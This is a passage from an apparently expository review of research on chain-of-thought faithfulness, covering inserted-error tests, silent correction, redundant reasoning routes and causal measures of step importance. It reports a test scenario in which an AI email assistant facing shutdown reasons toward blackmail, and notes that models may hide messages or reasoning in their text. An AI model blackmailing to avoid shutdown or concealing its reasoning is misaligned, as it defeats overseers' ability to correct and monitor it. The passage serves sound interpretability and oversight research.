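The warning's effects fit silent correction fairly well. It hardly changed how often the models got the right answer, but it made visible recoveries more common in all three, and about five times as common in Claude. Claude may already have been detecting some errors without writing about them until it was warned. But the warning may also have led it to check more, in which case the extra visible recoveries would be little evidence of what it detected without the warning. GPT-4 visibly repaired more than half of the errors even without a warning. Saffarini's near-zero detection rates, which came from asking newer models whether a chain contained an error, therefore can't be used to measure what models detect while writing.

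Ten stray characters sharply raised Claude's recovery rate, to between 98.5% and 100% depending on the dataset, and its text nearly always showed no sign of the recovery. The typos contain no information about which number is wrong or what it should be. If Claude was correcting the chain line by line, the typos must have made it check far more thoroughly and then say even less about what it found. It seems more plausible that the damaged text made Claude stop relying on the chain and answer from the question, as one would expect of a model with redundant routes to the answer. But the rise was only about ten points in GPT-4 and eight in Llama, and Claude's jump to almost 100% on every dataset could also come from some quirk in how it handled text of this kind.

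Under either explanation, the text was probably relevant. Claude followed the error in about a third of the baseline trials but in almost none of the trials with typos, so the quality of the surrounding text helped determine whether it relied on the number.

### Evidence for the right number

The third experiment, on GPT-4 alone, varied how easily the model could find the correct value. A copying error changes a number that has already appeared correctly, such as Josie's 5 tons, so the model can find the correct value earlier in the text. A calculation error changes a new result, such as 12 x 8, which the model has to recalculate. A propagated error changes both a new result and its next appearance, so the wrong value appears twice.

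| Dataset | Visible: copying / calculation / propagated (%) | Unexplained: copying / calculation / propagated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 73 / 68 / 25 | 27 / 9 / 7 |
| ASDiv | 67 / 51 / 16 | 31 / 23 / 36 |
| SVAMP | 68 / 55 / 14 | 30 / 21 / 41 |
| GSM8K | 58 / 52 / 13 | 37 / 27 / 14 |

GPT-4 recovered from 95–99% of the copying errors but only 26–54% of the propagated ones. Visible recoveries fell sharply on every dataset as the evidence for the right value weakened. Unexplained recoveries changed less, and on ASDiv and SVAMP they were more common when the error appeared twice than when it appeared once.

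Yee and colleagues infer that the two kinds of recovery rely on different mechanisms. If visible recovery comes from comparing the text with itself and with the question, it should become less frequent when the text repeats the error. Unexplained recovery on ASDiv and SVAMP did not, which suggests that the right answer came from a source the repeated error didn't affect. Many problems in these two datasets need only one operation, so GPT-4 could plausibly have answered them directly from the question. These results favour the rival readings more than any others in the study. On GSM8K, where problems usually take several steps, repeating the error halved the unexplained recoveries, as one would expect if the model was working from the text.

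One of the printed chains fits none of these categories. Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The researchers changed Samantha's $125 to $123 in two places. GPT-4 added $50 to $123 to get $173 for Daisy, then computed the total as $100 + $125 + $173 = $398. The right total is $400, and a model that followed the error throughout would have got $396. GPT-4 used the planted number for Daisy but silently restored the true one for Samantha, so it was neither working only from the question nor taking the text at face value.

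This is only one chain, but it is about as close as text alone can come to showing a silent correction. The study counts it as a failure to recover because the final answer is wrong. The rate of unchanged answers can therefore both miss and overcount silent corrections, and the missed ones may be more informative because a shortcut to the final answer can't explain them.

### One mechanism or two

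Yee and colleagues infer two mechanisms using dissociation, a method from psychology and neuroscience. If an intervention changes one behaviour and leaves another alone, or moves the two in opposite directions, researchers take this as evidence that different processes produce them. Yee and colleagues conclude that models have two modes of reasoning, one that they spell out for readers and one that the text doesn't fully capture. They overstate their results when they say that whatever raised one kind of recovery lowered the other, because the larger errors raised both kinds in Llama.

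Much of the pattern could come from a single internal signal that something is wrong, which varies in strength. When the signal is weak, the model follows the error. When it is moderate, the model uses the right value without comment, and when it is strong, the model writes out a repair. Making an error larger would then turn some of GPT-4's unexplained recoveries into visible ones. If Claude needed a much stronger signal before writing out a repair, the same change would mostly turn followed errors into unexplained recoveries. Repeating the error would weaken the signal, so some visible recoveries would become unexplained and some unexplained recoveries would become followed errors. The total number of unexplained recoveries could therefore rise or fall.

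On this account, most unexplained recoveries are silent corrections. But the account does not easily explain Claude's response to stray characters. A signal strong enough to prevent almost every error from spreading should have produced more visible repairs, but there were fewer. Researchers would need other evidence to find out whether the signal exists, such as expressions of doubt in the text or results from hidden-state probes, which are small classifiers that read information from the model's activations.

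### Whether a silent correction is unfaithful

Researchers disagree about whether silently correcting the error makes a model's chain unfaithful. Yee and colleagues say it does when the text leaves the recovery unexplained, because the written argument no longer supports the answer. Barez and colleagues reach a similar verdict in the original 2025 version of their paper. They argue that anyone who followed the written steps literally would have arrived at a different answer, so the model must have used some computation that the steps leave out.

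That last point is right, but the experimenter wrote the faulty step, so the planted 98 was never part of the model's report of its own process. Only the model's continuation can be an accurate or inaccurate report, so whether this defence works depends on what the model writes there.

If the continuation is "96 - 20 = 76", everything the model wrote is true and may well describe how it got the answer. The chain as a whole is inconsistent, but only because the experimenter inserted an error. If the continuation is "98 - 20 = 76", the defence fails, because the model has written a false equation of its own and, if it subtracted from 96, has misreported what it did. A continuation like "so 76 are left" falls in between. It contains nothing false, but it omits the step in which the model replaced the number.

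Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers often mistake omissions in a chain of thought for unfaithfulness. A model's computation is spread over many parts of the network, so any account of it in ordinary sentences has to leave things out. They criticize a different test from error insertion, in which the experimenter puts a hint in the prompt and calls the chain unfaithful if the hint changes the answer and the chain doesn't mention it. By other measures, many of the chains that failed this test were faithful, more than half of them for some models. When Zaman and Srivastava gave models a larger budget for generating text, the models mentioned the hint much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. They also found that a hint could influence the answer through the chain even when the chain didn't mention it.

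By analogy, a model that leaves out "98 should be 96" may have given an incomplete account rather than a false one. Claude's response to the warning supports this reading, since a small change in the instructions made it show more of its repairs. But the analogy covers only omissions, not false equations like "98 - 20 = 76", and the annotators grouped the two together. The published rates therefore don't show how many of Claude's unexplained recoveries were misreports.

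Barez and colleagues list silent correction as a failure, but they point out in their 2026 revision that a reader can find it without access to the model, because the steps contradict each other. When the chain is coherent, they think only examining the model's internals can reveal a hidden shortcut.

### Looking for silent corrections in unedited chains

The defence that the experimenter wrote the error doesn't apply when the model makes the mistake itself. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that recent reasoning models were only modestly accurate at detecting edits to their chains, and about as good at detecting edits to another model's chain. If a model often can't tell that a line has been edited, it may well handle a planted mistake much as it handles its own.

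Planted errors may still differ from those a model makes on its own. A strong model would rarely write 12 x 8 = 98, and Barez and colleagues warn that altered steps can fall outside what a model saw in training, which makes its behaviour less reliable. Yee and colleagues examined 74 incorrect chains that GPT-4 wrote without interference. In seven, it made a calculation error and followed it, and in another six it tried to skip steps in a way that resembled the unexplained recoveries. This is some evidence that the planted errors weren't wholly artificial, but not enough to estimate how often silent correction happens in ordinary use.

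Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "restoration error" in *Faith and Fate* for a mistake that a model makes and then silently fixes. They broke problems such as long multiplication into a graph of intermediate results, each computed from earlier ones. A restoration error occurs when a result is correct even though the model derived it from incorrect ones. They took this as a sign that the model had reached the result by a second route, memorisation from its training data, and had not noticed the mistake.

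*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for restoration errors in unedited chains of thought. Five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B) answered about 23,000 questions from GSM8K, the competition problems in MATH, and the mathematics and physics parts of MMLU. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then evaluated the responses. It discarded wrong answers, looked for steps containing a mistake that a later step fixed without acknowledgment, and re-examined each suspect step separately. It also had to set aside mistakes in steps that the rest of the solution never used.

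After the last check, the evaluator had flagged at most 0.12% of correct responses on GSM8K, 0.44% to 2.07% on MATH, and 0.22% to 2.14% on MMLU. Arcuschin and colleagues present this as a negative result. The only restoration errors they found probably came from dataset contamination, meaning the questions and answers had been in the models' training data. They found none in early experiments on programming-contest problems that the models couldn't have seen.

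The printed examples suggest that even these low rates include false alarms. GPT-4o wrote y = 2 x y where it needed y = 2 x 70, then used the right equation two steps later, which looks more like a typing slip than a reasoning mistake. DeepSeek V3 calculated a negative price for a banana, wrote that the problem statement must be faulty, and continued with the positive number. Llama wrote that someone should stand at least one foot beyond a dragon's flames, but never used that statement later.

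The clearest case is from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had to work out how much earlier than Wayne an actress called Bernadette should leave for a premiere. It first said that she must leave 9 minutes before Wayne arrives, then said 21 minutes, and went on to the correct answer without mentioning the contradiction. But it wrote out the second calculation in full, so this would probably have counted as a faithful recovery under the annotation rules that Yee and colleagues used.

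Barez and colleagues, who include Arcuschin, cite this research in both versions of their paper for the claim that silent corrections appear frequently in multi-step mathematics. The search doesn't show that they are frequent. It doesn't show that they are rare either, because its percentages are shares of all correct responses, not of all mistakes. If a model made a mistake in one GSM8K chain in a thousand and silently corrected every one, the search would have found a rate of 0.1%, about the highest it did find on that dataset. The evaluator may also have missed cases, and Arcuschin and colleagues think a better one might find some.

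Their evidence for contamination is also weak. They show that Gemini 2.0 Pro could recall a length from a 1997 university competition problem and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recall conditions from a 1963 one. The search used different models and a different set of problems, so these examples make memorisation plausible but don't show that it produced the flagged answers.

Claude 3 Opus may also have remembered the answers in the inserted-error tests rather than corrected the errors, because GSM8K and the other three arithmetic datasets had been public for years before it came out. But memory alone doesn't explain why Claude got the answer wrong in 36% of problems when the planted number was off by 1 and in only 11% of the same problems when it was off by 101.

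## The case that the answer could be reached in more than one way

A model that has memorized an answer may still work through its written steps, and either the memorized answer or the steps could be enough to produce its final answer. An inserted error would then leave the final answer unchanged, even if the steps had helped to produce it and the model never corrected the error.

Suppose a traveller sets both her phone and a bedside clock to ring at seven. Both ring, and she wakes up. If either had failed, the other would have woken her, so neither made a difference by itself. But it would be strange to say that neither woke her. Philosophers call it overdetermination when an effect has several causes at once, each of which would have been enough.

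Now suppose she sets the clock for five past seven and switches it off after the phone wakes her. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and keeps a backup from doing so. The phone woke her, but if its battery had died, the clock would have woken her at five past.

In the pencil sum, overdetermination would mean that the written line 12 x 8 = 96 and a calculation directly from the question both lead the model to 76. Preemption would mean that the model works from the written line and uses the question only when that line is missing or looks wrong. In both cases the line helped cause the original answer, even though editing it doesn't change the answer.

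### Causes that researchers miss inside a network

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks face the same difficulty. To find out what a component does, they usually disable it, or give it the activation it would have had on another input, and measure how much the output changes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this practice to the philosopher David Lewis, who said that an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause and not without it. Lewis thought such dependence was enough for causation but not required for it. Mueller argues that researchers who treat it as required will overlook real causes.

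In one of Mueller's examples, two neurons each raise the activation of a third, which levels off, so the two together raise it little more than either alone. Suppose each neuron adds 4 to a score that a logistic function turns into the probability of an answer. The probability is 50% with neither neuron active, 98.2% with one, and 99.97% with both. If both are active, disabling one lowers the probability by less than two percentage points. A researcher who disables one neuron at a time would therefore probably conclude that neither matters, even though either alone raises the probability by 48 points.

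Mueller cites several signs that redundancy is common in trained networks. For example, engineers can often remove many of a network's connections with little loss in performance. Preemption also occurs in some language models, which have "backup heads", components that take over when researchers disable the ones that normally do the job. In the "Hydra effect", other parts of the network similarly make up for a disabled part. Disabling one component at a time reveals the active component but not its backup. To find the backup, researchers have to keep the active component disabled and search again.

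These findings make redundant routes plausible, but they concern components that compensate for each other while the network processes a text. They don't show that a model that has written out a solution could also solve the problem directly from the question. Mueller conceded in 2024 that no one had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components cause the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. This is a reason to measure the probability the model assigns to its answer, which can fall slightly after an edit even when the answer stays the same.

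### What removing a route measures

Suppose a model's written route gives the right answer on 90% of questions and a direct route from the question does so on 80%. The routes succeed or fail independently, and the model is right if either succeeds. It is wrong only when both fail, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. Without the written route, accuracy falls to 0.80, so the measured effect of that route is 0.18, even though it would be right 90% of the time by itself.

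If w is the success rate of the written route and d that of the direct route, then

Effect of removing the written route = w(1 − d)

The effect therefore depends heavily on how often the direct route fails. Even a written route that never fails has an effect of only 0.20 here, and if the direct route succeeded 99% of the time, the effect could not exceed 0.01. A small effect may mean that the model has another reliable way to reach the answer, rather than that it doesn't use its written reasoning.

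The assumption of independence is probably false, because a question that is hard by one route is often hard by the other. If the direct route succeeded only on questions that the written route also got right, accuracy would fall from 0.90 to 0.80. If the two routes never failed on the same question, it would fall from 1.00 to 0.80. So the effect is between 0.10 and 0.20 however the failures overlap, which is still far below 0.90.

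Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use two quantities that separate what the calculation runs together. They adapt them from the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation. The probability of necessity starts from a case in which the model was right and asks how likely it would have been to go wrong with one step corrupted. The probability of sufficiency starts from a case in which the model was wrong and asks how likely it would have been to get the answer right with a given chain. In simplified notation:

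PN = P(A′ ≠ y | A = y)

PS = P(A″ = y | A ≠ y)

Here y is the correct answer and A is the model's answer. A′ is its answer after someone corrupts a step and the model rewrites everything that follows, and A″ is its answer when it receives the chain.

Yu and colleagues define necessity for a single step and sufficiency for a whole chain, but both ideas apply to anything an experimenter can add or remove, including a whole route. In the example, the model is right with the written route and wrong without it on 18% of the questions. It is right on 98% of them with both routes, so the written route has a low necessity of 0.18 / 0.98, or about 0.18. It is wrong on 20% of them without the written route, so that route has a high sufficiency of 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.90.

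A test that inserts an error into the reasoning behind a correct answer can only estimate how necessary that reasoning was, and low necessity leaves open how sufficient it was. By the same logic, Mueller advises researchers who study components to switch a component off when it is active and on when it is inactive.

Yu and colleagues count a chain as sufficient if it ends in the right answer, without requiring that the model would otherwise have been wrong. A chain of pure filler would therefore pass on any question the model can answer directly. This hardly matters for shortening chains, which was their purpose. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, one version of their method cut the average GSM8K solution from 8.1 steps to 2.0 without losing accuracy. But estimating sufficiency takes more care, because their check can't show that a written route would work if the direct route failed.

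### When the written route gives the wrong number

So far, the experimenter has removed the written route. An inserted error leaves that route in place but makes it produce a wrong answer. If the success rates stay the same, the written route now gives the wrong answer, 78, in 90% of trials, and the direct route gives the correct answer, 76, in 80%.

| Written route | Direct route | Share of trials | Model's answer |
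|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 76 | 0.72 | 76 or 78 |
| 78 | Fails | 0.18 | 78 |
| Fails | 76 | 0.08 | 76 |
| Fails | Fails | 0.02 | Something else |

Let c be the share of conflicts in which the model answers 76. Its accuracy after the error is then 0.08 + 0.72c. A model that always uses the answer from its written reasoning gets 8% right, one that always uses the answer from the question gets 80%, and one that picks between them at random gets 44%. Without the written route, all three would get 80%. To explain why an answer survives an inserted error, we therefore need to know why the model favoured 76, as well as that it had more than one route to an answer.

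In the simplest explanation, each route would add support for its own answer, as Mueller's two neurons add to a shared score, and the model would give the answer with more support. A model that gives more weight to the question than to its own text would then answer 76 without needing to detect the error.

If the model favours 76 because 98 doesn't match its own value for 12 x 8, it is doing much of what silent correction requires, but it may never put the corrected 96 back into the written plan. The difference is small in a two-line sum, but in a longer chain it affects whether the intermediate results are correct.

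If the model adds up fixed amounts of support, c should also be the same for small and large errors, but in the experiments by Yee and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus recovered more often from the larger ones. To account for this, the redundancy reading has to let the model's choice depend on how plausible the written number or its consequences look, which is also part of the correction reading.

Mueller also discusses a puzzle devised by the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Her ducking depended on the boulder and her survival depended on her ducking, but her survival didn't depend on the boulder, since she would also have survived if it had never moved. An inserted error that triggers a correction works the same way. It changes what the model computes, and that computation keeps the answer right, so the answer is the same with or without the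 error. Comparing only the answers would therefore miss the error's effect on the computation.

### A proposed limit on the number of routes

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, acknowledge that a model with redundant routes would look decorative when they delete one sentence at a time. They try to rule this out with a bound on the number of routes. Suppose a model has k independent pathways, each sufficient to reach the answer. Deleting a step, they argue, can disrupt at most 1/k of the pathways, so the share of steps whose deletion changes the answer should be at most 1/k. If N is that share, then:

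N ≤ 1/k, and therefore k ≤ 1/N (rounded up)

GPT-5.4 changed its answer after only 0.1% of deletions when judging the sentiment of short reviews. They conclude that the redundancy reading would require this model to have at least 1,000 pathways, and they reject the reading here because that number is absurd.

The conclusion reverses the inequality. With N = 0.001, the bound says that k is at most 1,000, and two pathways satisfy it comfortably.

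The premise is also wrong about what happens when a model loses a pathway. If a model has two or more sufficient pathways with no steps in common, deleting any one sentence leaves at least one pathway intact, so the answer stays the same and N is zero. A rate of 0.1% is about what two reliable pathways would produce with an occasional slip. For k pathways to produce a rate of 1/k, the model would have to commit to one at random and be unable to switch when a step is missing. It would then lack the backup that the redundancy reading proposes.

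The bound also fails when several pathways share steps. A chain might set up a problem in six sentences and then finish it in three alternative ways, each one sentence long. Deleting any of the first six sentences breaks all three pathways, while deleting one of the endings breaks only one. Six of the nine deletions therefore change the answer, so N is 0.67, which is above 1/3, and the bound would wrongly allow no more than two pathways. The word "independent" may be meant to exclude such cases, but real solutions usually share at least their reading of the problem.

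The bound also counts only routes that pass through written sentences. Deleting sentences cannot interrupt a route that goes straight from the question to the answer. If GPT-5.4 can classify a review as negative without written reasoning, which seems likely for a one-line review, N will be close to zero whatever reasoning it writes.

None of this shows that GPT-5.4 had redundant routes. A weakness of the redundancy reading is that it can explain almost any failure to find an effect. Its defenders need evidence that the written route could have produced the answer on its own, and easy questions rarely provide it because the direct route rarely fails on them.

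### Steps that can stand in for each other

A chain of thought can also reach the same result in more than one way. If a model writes 12 x 8 = 96 and then checks it with 80 + 16 = 96, it can lose either line and still have the number. Zhao and colleagues describe this as the difference between "and" and "or". An "and" step contributes to the answer only together with the steps before it, so corrupting it changes the answer. An "or" step provides an alternative to the earlier steps, so corrupting it doesn't change the answer as long as the earlier steps are sound. A test that checks only whether a step is necessary will misclassify "or" steps as unused.

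*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced the True Thinking Score, which tests each step in two settings. All the earlier steps are intact in the first setting, while in the second the researchers add small random amounts to the numbers in all of them. In each setting, they test both the original step and a version altered in the same way. Each time, they ask for the answer immediately after the step and record the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full chain. They never alter the question.

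Effect = P(original answer, with original step) − P(original answer, with altered step)

TTS = ½(|effect with intact earlier steps| + |effect with altered earlier steps|)

The first term measures necessity and the second sufficiency. Taking absolute values means that a harmful step scores as highly as a helpful one of the same strength. For the line that checks the pencil multiplication, invented but plausible figures might look like this:

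| Earlier line | Probability of 76 with original check | Probability of 76 with altered check | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 x 8 = 96 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 12 x 8 = 98 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

The score is half of 0.71, or about 0.36. Someone who tested only the intact chain would have seen an effect of 0.01 and concluded that the model did not use the check to reach its answer.

Zhao and colleagues applied the score to eleven open models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. On the MATH benchmark, over 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's. A score that low means the two effects add up to at most one percentage point of probability. Scores were also very uneven. For a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult competition for American school students, the average score was about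 0.03 and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

This is better evidence that a step is decorative than deletion provides, because the score counts a step's ability to replace the steps before it. But the score misses any contribution that the question makes unnecessary. If the model can work out 76 directly from the question, it will do so whether or not the check is altered, even when the earlier line reads 98. Both effects will then be near zero, even though the check might have been enough for a model that couldn't do the sum by itself to reach 76.

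Asking for the answer straight after each step can also understate how much early steps matter in a long solution. Most of the work is still to come at that point, so the model may have little chance of answering correctly with or without the step, and a step that sets up the later work will score close to zero. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, which could reflect this limitation as well as a real difference in how much the steps matter.

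Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, found that the measured importance of a reasoning step can depend on when the model has to answer. They tested a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on ten hard MATH problems and measured the importance of each sentence in two ways. When they interrupted the model and forced an answer, calculations seemed to matter most. When they let it finish its reasoning 100 times from each point, sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty mattered more. This is probably because a model that has a plan will do the calculation anyway, so any particular sentence of arithmetic is easy to replace. The study is small, but it suggests that a low importance score after a forced answer is weak evidence that a planning step had no effect on the model's reasoning.

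Removing many steps at once helps test whether low-scoring steps are backups for each other. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's solutions, the model kept most of its accuracy, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. If the low-scoring steps had been backups for each other, removing them together should have lowered accuracy more, so most were probably unnecessary once the model had the remaining steps. They could still have been backups for those remaining steps, or have helped the model write them.

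Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, extend this approach by looking for a minimal core, the smallest set of steps that preserves the model's answer. They approximate it by deleting steps one at a time for as long as the answer stays the same. Across six benchmarks, this removed 46% of the steps on average and kept the original answer in 86% of cases. GPT-5's solutions to GSM8K problems shrank from 9.8 steps to 3.8. They test sets of steps as well as single steps because a step can seem unimportant when another step duplicates it.

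A chain may have more than one core, and two cores with no step in common would be direct evidence of two written routes to the answer. But the procedure stops after finding one core. It also stops once no single step can be deleted safely, so the core may be larger than necessary. That could explain why GPT-5 seemed to need almost four steps for grade-school arithmetic, which it can presumably often do with none.

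### Making a model use a step it had ignored

If a model could reach its answer through its written reasoning but reaches it another way, it should be possible to change how much it relies on each. Zhao and colleagues tried this by changing the model's activations. They subtracted the average activations at low-scoring steps from the average at high-scoring steps, and used the difference as a direction for shifting the activations. Shifting them one way should make the model rely more on a chosen step, and shifting them the other way should make it rely less.

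The first test used the disputed kind of unchanged answer, in which the model had answered correctly before a step and still did so after the step's numbers were altered. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, pushing the model towards greater reliance turned 50% to 56% of these right answers wrong, depending on the set of competition problems. A random push of the same size did so in no more than 4% of cases. In a Llama model, pushing in the same direction had a weaker effect, turning between 14% and 38% of the right answers wrong.

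The altered step could therefore influence the answer, but something else usually determined it. This fits the idea that the model could reach the answer in more than one way, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had no way of using the step. It is less clear that the model followed the altered numbers once the researchers intervened, because the published rates count any wrong answer, including those unrelated to the inserted error. The rates also come from whichever layer of the network gave the strongest result.

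The reverse experiment avoids part of this problem, because damaging a model's activations can easily produce a wrong answer but will rarely produce a right one by chance. The researchers took cases in which the altered step had changed a model's answer from right to wrong, and pushed the model to rely less on that step. This restored the right answer in 35% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the problems.

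Random pushes also restored the right answer in 21% to 77% of cases. Zhao and colleagues use these pushes as a baseline and stress that their own direction usually did better. But random pushes disturb the faulty step without adding any information about the right answer, so when they restored it, the model must still have been able to get it from the earlier lines or the question. This is preemption again, but with the written error as the active cause and the correct route as the backup.

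### Sentences that come back

A model that can keep writing after an edit may restore what the experimenter removed. If the experimenter deletes 12 x 8 = 96 from the pencil sum, the model will probably write it again in the next line. The answer then stays the same because the line is back, but the model might have failed if it couldn't write the line anywhere.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, developed a way to remove content more thoroughly. They have the model write a new continuation from the point where a sentence stood, then search the new text for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If one is similar enough, they start again from there. The number of rounds it takes before the content stays away is the sentence's resilience. They then compare the outcomes of continuations that never return to the idea with the outcomes when the original sentence is present:

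Importance = D_KL[p(outcome | content absent) ‖ p(outcome | sentence present)]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

The researchers tested this on a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. They collected 20 reasoning chains that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, the smallest with 32 billion parameters. After a single round of resampling, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. Once the researchers kept the removed content from coming back, sentences that planned a course of action stood out as more important. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the outcome.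 A sentence can therefore seem unimportant either because it has little effect or because the model would have written it later anyway.

Continuations that never return to an idea may differ from the rest in other ways, for instance because the model took a different approach from the start, and some of the effect the method measures may come from those differences. The idea could also remain in the model's activations after it has disappeared from the text. This is a bigger concern for a product like 12 x 8, which a capable model can hold without writing it down, than for a plan that takes many sentences to work out.

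Macar and colleagues also asked whether models respond differently to inserted text than to text they might have written themselves. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or alternative plans. Some were handwritten, some came from another model, and others from the same model in a different chain. For comparison, they had the model generate many possible sentences at the point of insertion and chose ones with the intended meaning. The table shows how often the model carried on as if the sentence weren't there.

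| Source of the sentence | Blackmail (%) | Whistleblowing (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 25.7 | 24.2 |
| Same model, different chain | 27.6 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
| Same model, same point | 11.4 | 7.1 | 32.3 |

In the two decision-making scenarios, the models ignored inserted text at least about twice as often as text they had generated on the spot. The difference in final decisions was even larger. Inserted sentences barely changed how often the models chose blackmail or whistleblowing, while some of the models' own sentences eliminated the behaviour. Taken alone, these results suggest that inserted-error tests make written reasoning look less important than it is, because a capable model would hardly write a line like 12 x 8 = 98.

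The results on MATH suggest the opposite. The model ignored 9.2% of the handwritten sentences but 32.3% of its own, although its own had a slightly larger average effect on the surrounding text. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context than changes to a strategy do. The inserted sentences also contained no false values, so the model did not face a choice like the one between 76 and 78.

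## Whether the model needed the written steps

If a model can work out 12 x 8 - 20 without writing anything, it will probably still answer 76 after a false first line is inserted, whichever of the three readings is right. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many unchanged answers come from questions that were easy for the model. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a 2024 blog post, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that not needing a chain is very different from writing one that misreports the model's reasoning, and that experiments with edited chains reveal little about such misreporting.

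These experiments test whether the question affects the answer only through the text of the chain. nostalgebraist points out that a chain can pass this test and still be misleading, for instance if the model hides a message in the wording. An accurate chain can also fail if the model finished its reasoning before writing it down.

nostalgebraist also imagines a psychology experiment. The experimenter asks a volunteer which language people in Paris mostly speak, then takes control of the volunteer's voice with a machine. The volunteer explains, helplessly, that Paris is in France and that the French all speak Italian, and regains control just in time to supply the last word. "Italian" would fit what came before, and "French" would be true. An honest person would probably say "French", and the experimenter would conclude that the stated reasoning was unfaithful.

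This is a good reply to anyone who treats an unchanged answer as a misreport, as Barez and colleagues do when they count silent correction as unfaithful. It doesn't favour any of the three readings, because the volunteer knows the answer in advance and also recognises that "Italian" is wrong. Nor does it show whether a model's unedited chains are accurate. A model that has already settled on an answer can write any chain that leads to it, and nostalgebraist expects misleading chains where training gives models a reason to hide their reasoning.

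The argument also applies only where the model can reach the answer without the chain. A network can do only a limited number of consecutive calculations before it produces each token, so a longer calculation has to pass its intermediate results through the text. nostalgebraist thinks this is why chains help and rows of dots usually don't. If that's right, inserted errors should change few answers on easy questions and many on hard ones.

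The scores from 2023 fit this prediction, with ARC Easy lowest and AQuA highest. Lanham and colleagues compared larger and smaller models by how often writing a chain changes the answer, but Bentham and Stringham (2024) found a problem with this measure in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. A weak model that nearly always picks the same option will rarely change its answer, so it seems to ignore its chain. After they corrected for this in three families of models, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the score. The measure may therefore reflect how capable a model is and show little about how accurately the model describes its reasoning.

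### Error propagation on harder tasks

Jia and Mu tested the prediction in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* by running the continuation test on tasks of different difficulty. They used three small open models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that earlier language models did badly on. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They then edited one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain and had the model continue from there.

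On GSM8K, they changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On the other two, they inserted a false statement, such as one that confidently asserted a wrong answer or ruled out the right one. Gemma alone produced 21,238 continuations. They sorted these into three types using keyword rules and a language model, Claude Haiku. In error propagation, the final answer was wrong. In self-correction, the final answer was right and the model addressed the error in its text. In silent bypass, the final answer was right and the model continued as if the error weren't there.

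| Model | Task | Accuracy (%) | Silent bypass (%) | Self-correction (%) | Error propagation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemma | MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Gemma | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama | GSM8K | 55.3 | 79.7 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama | MMLU | 40.8 | 7.5 | 29.8 | 62.8 |
| Llama | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 65.5 |
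| Distilled DeepSeek | GSM8K | 38.5 | 83.9 | 10.9 | 5.1 |
| Distilled DeepSeek | MMLU | 52.4 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 2.7 |
| Distilled DeepSeek | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2 | 41.0 | 42.3 | 16.8 |

Gemma's error propagation rose from 3.9% to 22.3% to 40.9% as its accuracy fell. On every task, Llama was less accurate than Gemma and had more error propagation. Both difficulty and the type of error vary in these comparisons, so Jia and Mu rely more on comparisons that hold the error type fixed. All five kinds of false statement changed more answers on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Within MMLU, where every question has four options, the rate was 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%.

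That is decent evidence that many unchanged answers in small models come from easy questions. But some of the increase may come from lucky guesses. If Gemma answers some four-option questions reliably and picks at random on the rest, fewer than 3% of its correct answers would be guesses at 93% accuracy, but about 59% would be at 36% accuracy. Almost any edit could change a guessed answer, whether or not the original steps had contributed to it.

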